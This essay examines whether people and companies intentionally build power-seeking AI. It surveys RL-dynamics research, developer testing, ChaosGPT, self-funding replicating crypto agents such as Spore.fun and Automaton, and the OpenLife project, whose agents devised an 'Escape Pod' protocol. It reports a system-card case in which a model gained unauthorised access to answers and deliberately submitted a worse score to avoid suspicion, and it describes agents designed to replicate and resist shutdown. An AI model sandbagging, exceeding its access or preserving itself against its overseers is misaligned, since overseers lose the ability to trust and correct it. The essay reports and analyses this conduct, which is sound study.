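Training on many kinds of task may favour the most general habits. *Physics of RL*, an earlier essay, explores this with a simple mathematical model. A trick that works on only one kind of task is reinforced only by that kind, whereas thinking about what the grader wants can help on all of them, and each new kind of task strengthens it. If this habit helps on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as the tricks do, enough variety makes it dominant even if it was rare at first. *Physics of RL* notes that the same reasoning could apply to instrumental power-seeking.

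Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a fuller mathematical framework and tests it on real models. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. Gathering resources and access could be another such strategy, so a developer who wanted only a versatile agent might get a power-seeking one. That remains a conjecture, since Soubki and colleagues measured agreement with hints and Højmark and colleagues measured deference to graders, rather than power-seeking.

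### What developers test for and train against

Developers can also use training to make models better behaved. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness, fairness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). Its researchers found that the trained models improved on most of more than 50 independent tests, including in areas the training had not covered. The improvements persisted when testers tried to undo them.

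Some developers explicitly treat power-seeking as a fault. In *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), Anthropic listed power-seeking among the behaviours it had reduced, along with deception and flattery. Developers also publish system cards, reports on a model's abilities and risks, which include embarrassing results. Højmark and colleagues cite the card for Claude Mythos, which describes how the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

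That case also shows why good test results are not enough. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) argues that developers must also be able to show that training did not reward subversion, that the model never attempted it while in use inside the company, and that they would notice if the model reasoned about attempting it.

These efforts are evidence against the idea that leading developers want their models to seek power for themselves. They are much weaker evidence against the claim that developers knowingly risk it, because a company that measures power-seeking, finds some and releases the model anyway knows more about the risk than one that never looked.

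The experiments do not show how often companies make that choice, because researchers set the goals and no company had to decide whether to keep the result. Anthropic's releases of successive Claude versions come closest to a real decision. Anthropic released Opus 4.8, which behaved better than its predecessors on Vending-Bench but performed worse, and later released Fable 5, which used the power-seeking tactics again. But Andon Labs' results cannot show whether Anthropic knew about the change before releasing Fable 5, or whether it would have given up any performance to prevent it.

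## The record: what people, companies and governments have built, and why

People who release AI agents choose the agents' goals for their own purposes rather than for an experiment, as researchers do, and many have publicly explained what they wanted. Competition had little influence on the builders who most clearly wanted an AI to gain money or power for itself. It mattered more when companies and governments expanded what AI is allowed to do, but in those cases nobody asked for an AI that seeks power.

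### An agent told to seize power

In April 2023, a user of Auto-GPT told the program to destroy humanity. Auto-GPT lets a language model plan and carry out long tasks without further prompting. The user called this version ChaosGPT and documented its progress on YouTube. According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, it ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and could browse the web, save files, run code and communicate with other AI agents. The user told it to act as a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI" and gave it goals that included world domination and immortality.

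ChaosGPT achieved almost nothing. It looked up nuclear weapons, failed to recruit other AI tools and posted tweets, according to Know Your Meme, a website that documents internet culture.

ChaosGPT is the only case here in which a builder asked for domination outright, and its builder was not responding to a competitor. The videos suggest that the builder wanted an audience, so it is unclear how serious the attempt was. Writing the goal took a few lines of text, but ChaosGPT lacked the ability to achieve it. Its failure is poor evidence about later systems, because it ran on GPT-3.5, which was far less capable than the models available in 2026.

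### Agents that pay for themselves

Other builders want agents that can keep themselves running. Such an agent earns the money to pay for its own computing, and some can also copy themselves. Anyone who builds one therefore intends at least a little power-seeking. The power at stake depends on how well the agent earns and who can switch it off. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, argue that agents able to sustain and extend their own operation are a near-term possibility.

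Truth Terminal, a chatbot that Andy Ayrey created in 2024 as performance art, was an early sign that an agent could attract money. The investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in Bitcoin, and fans launched a cryptocurrency in its honour that reached a value of $1 billion. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) recounts that Ayrey responded to this unexpected wealth by considering a charitable trust for the agent's assets, with trustees to oversee and guide it.

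Marvin Tong and the team behind Phala Network, a decentralised computing service, launched the fundraising contest Spore.fun in December 2024 as a "Hunger Games for AI agents". *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) describes the rules. Each agent issued a meme coin, a cryptocurrency whose price depends mostly on popularity, and promoted it on the social network X. If its coins reached a total value of $500,000, the agent could reproduce by copying its settings into a new agent, with random changes to such things as how often it posted. An agent that missed the target within a set period, such as 14 days, had to shut down. The agents paid for their computing with the money they raised, and ran in sealed sections of computer chips that even the machine's owner could not read or alter.

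The original agent had two child agents, Adam and Eve. The third generation had six agents, the fourth had four and the fifth had one. By 18 May 2025 only the original was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet.

The developers kept some control over the project, even though its creed was that only AI may create AI. Traders' bots were buying up new agents' coins the moment they appeared, so the developers changed the launch procedure twice to protect later generations. They also kept a kill switch.

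Spore.fun is weak evidence about what selection favours. Adam and Eve had identical code, and speculators rushed to buy both coins almost immediately. If a craze among speculators determines which agents reproduce, the inherited settings hardly matter. Five generations are also too few to show much.

People did, however, choose to make one line of agents harsher. Adam posted that he wanted no "human-interaction features" in his descendants, while Eve welcomed human suggestions. Hu and Rong attribute this difference to the conversations stored in each agent's memory, not to any real intent. Tong nevertheless based policy on this difference, with a "fast, brutal, merciless" regime for Adam's descendants and a more protective one for Eve's.

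Conway Research claimed in February 2026 that its open-source software, *Automaton*, creates agents that pay their own running costs and replicate, with "No human operator required". Each automaton starts with a cryptocurrency wallet, access to a computer and an opening instruction from its creator. As its balance falls, it switches to a cheaper AI model and drops inessential tasks, then cuts its reasoning to a minimum while looking for any source of revenue. It stops when the balance reaches zero. A successful automaton rents another computer for a child automaton, puts money in the child's wallet and writes its opening instruction.

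Automatons also have a constitution of three laws, which each child automaton inherits. The laws forbid harm and deception, require honest work and rank avoiding harm above survival. They are far stricter than the "don't get caught" rule in Hendrycks's scenario. But an automaton that is almost out of money has the most to gain from breaking them, and anyone who downloads the software can delete them before running it.

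The claim about human operators is also exaggerated. An automaton's creator can read its logs, audit every change it makes to itself and top up its balance with a single command. More generally, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a 2026 survey, notes that a wallet does not make an agent independent, because operators can still shut down the models and servers it relies on.

Conway rents computing to such agents and describes AIs as the customers of its cloud service, so it has a commercial reason to want many of them. Phala's network also hosted Spore.fun's agents for a fee. Companies like these can profit from agents that must pay to keep running, even if the agents are of little use to anyone else.

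Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected to "lengthening the feedback distance between humans and AIs" in a reply to Automaton's developer, who goes by the name Sigil. He said that doing so currently produces "slop instead of solving useful problems for people", according to ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates*. If he is right, agents with less supervision serve people worse, and competition for customers should put them at a disadvantage.

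### A research project that removed the ban on power-seeking

For *OpenLife*, a Japanese research project, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) built six agents on OpenClaw, an open-source platform whose default instructions include "do not pursue self-preservation, replication, resource acquisition, or power-seeking". They deleted this clause and told the agents that they were artificial life, living in the real world. Each agent had a computing budget, and the researchers treated running out of money as death.

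The agents then acted on their own initiative much more often, although Masumori and colleagues made other changes during the same period and cannot isolate the cause. Still, no agent earned enough to keep going on the initial balance of $600, so from 9 May the researchers paid an allowance of $15 a day. In mid-June, after about twelve weeks, an agent called sami made the project's first sale, a book of its own essays, for $5, a third of a day's allowance.

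The agents took some steps to preserve themselves. They devised an "Escape Pod" protocol, in which the group would confirm that an agent's host computer had died before an encrypted copy of the agent could move elsewhere. Masumori and colleagues saw no attempts to seize resources or escape containment. They caution that this does not guarantee safety, because humans controlled the agents' budgets and could halt any of them.

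OpenLife is the clearest case of builders knowingly accepting a risk of power-seeking, since they read a ban on power-seeking and removed the ban. They wanted to study whether an agent could maintain itself on the open internet, and were not forced to act by competition. Three of them had already stated the ambition in an earlier project, described in *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (2024), where the goal is an artificial agent that lives for itself, "not as a tool for humans".

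### Why builders give up control

Hu and colleagues interviewed thirteen people who had experience deploying agents on decentralised networks, and analysed ten public talks, most of them from a 2025 Ethereum summit. The main motive the study found for doing this was trust. Someone who buys a cryptocurrency takes the risk that its creator will suddenly sell a large holding and leave other buyers with worthless coins. If only the agent holds the keys to the wallet, the creator cannot do this. Other interviewees distrusted companies that could secretly alter an agent or hold too much power over it.

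This gives builders a commercial reason to give up control of an AI, even if doing so doesn't make it better at its job. Hendrycks expects agents to spread because they achieve more for their owners, but an agent its owner can't control may spread because customers trust it more than they trust the owner. If enough customers do, a builder who keeps control could lose business to one who gives it up.

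Hu and colleagues also describe competition for investors. Attention brings an agent money, which brings more attention, and agents adjust their public stories to attract both. This competition comes close to rewarding agents directly for influence. But one interviewee said buyers saw the coins as game tokens and did not much care if they lost their money. Customers who need an agent to manage payroll may want something quite different.

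An agent that nobody can interfere with appeals to customers, but it is hard to stop when it goes wrong. A kill switch would let the builder stop it, but would also restore the control that customers wanted the builder to give up. The problem is limited for now because, as another interviewee pointed out, most agents fail when someone cuts off their data feeds or their access to outside services.

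Some builders understood the risk. One developer warned that agents can set harmful goals on their own. However, Hu and colleagues found that builders had not fully anticipated many of the problems before deployment, so others presumably learned about the risk afterwards. The study consisted of thirteen interviews with known developers and people they recommended, so it can show that a motive exists but not how common it is.

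### Belief in AI as humanity's successor

Some prominent people welcome the prospect of AI taking over from humans, and Hendrycks and colleagues quote three of them in the *Overview*. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, sees AI as the next step in cosmic evolution and has suggested that keeping it under human control is "speciesist", or prejudiced in favour of one's own species. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, believes that succession to AI is inevitable and that people should not resist it. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has said that humans will not remain the crown of creation, and he accepts this because he sees them as a small part of a larger development towards complexity.

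Someone with these beliefs has a reason to let AI gain power even when they face no competitor. They might also oppose safeguards that others would accept, because the safeguards would delay something they consider good. But the quotations are about the future of intelligence, and do not describe any system that these men built to seek power.

OpenLife's builders have put a milder version of the idea into practice. They hope for coexistence rather than succession, with AI systems that pursue their own survival and are still compatible with human interests. They thanked their agents by name for helping to shape the research.

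### Wider permissions and fewer limits

Competition is easier to see in the market for personal agents. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened its Dots agents to subscribers paying $20 a month. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (December 2026) reports that Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, using accounts the user connects. Their competitors include Meta's Muse. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*.

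An assistant that can pay for a flight is more useful than one that can only find it, so companies competing for users have a reason to offer agents with more access. This supports Hendrycks's expectation that people will give agents accounts and discretion, but it does not show that the most successful agents will be those that seek power. Users grant the access for their own errands, and having permission to spend someone's money is different from having a goal of accumulating money. The companies still take on a known risk, because an agent that misbehaves can do more damage with an email account and a credit card than without them.

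Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause is less direct evidence than the agents themselves. In November, the Center for AI Safety, where Hendrycks works, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. The organisers cited the dropped commitments, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). Because Hendrycks works for the organiser, the statement is not independent support for his theory. The decision itself is still relevant because it removed a limit on what Anthropic may build, although it did not give any model a goal of gaining power.

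The US government has resisted limits for a different purpose. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026) traces the dispute to Anthropic's request for assurances that the government would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

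The government's argument suggests that it wants AI that obeys the military without interference from a supplier. Such a system could greatly increase the state's power, and autonomous weapons would give AI more discretion over the use of force. But the government's refusal to rule out a use doesn't show that it has ordered a system for it, and a military that objects to a supplier's influence is unlikely to want an AI with ambitions of its own. The dispute is therefore better evidence that governments want to use AI to gain power than that they want to build power-seeking AI.

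### Calls for a slower pace

Many people who build advanced AI have asked for restraint. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter urging the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, who lead rival efforts, backed the call.

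Amodei followed it with detailed proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

These appeals count against the idea that leading developers want AI to take power from people. Because the proposed rules would bind everyone, the appeals also fit Hendrycks's view that competitors find it hard to hold back alone. This makes Anthropic's position look less contradictory, since a company may refuse to stop by itself and still accept a delay that its rivals must observe too.

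The appeals may also serve the companies' interests. Axios reports in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules to its own advantage. Even if Sacks is right about the motive, executives who publicly ask for protection against a danger cannot later claim they didn't know about it.

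Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October. These cases fit the unintended route better than a deliberate one, because nobody ordered the misbehaviour. However, each disclosure makes similar incidents easier to foresee.
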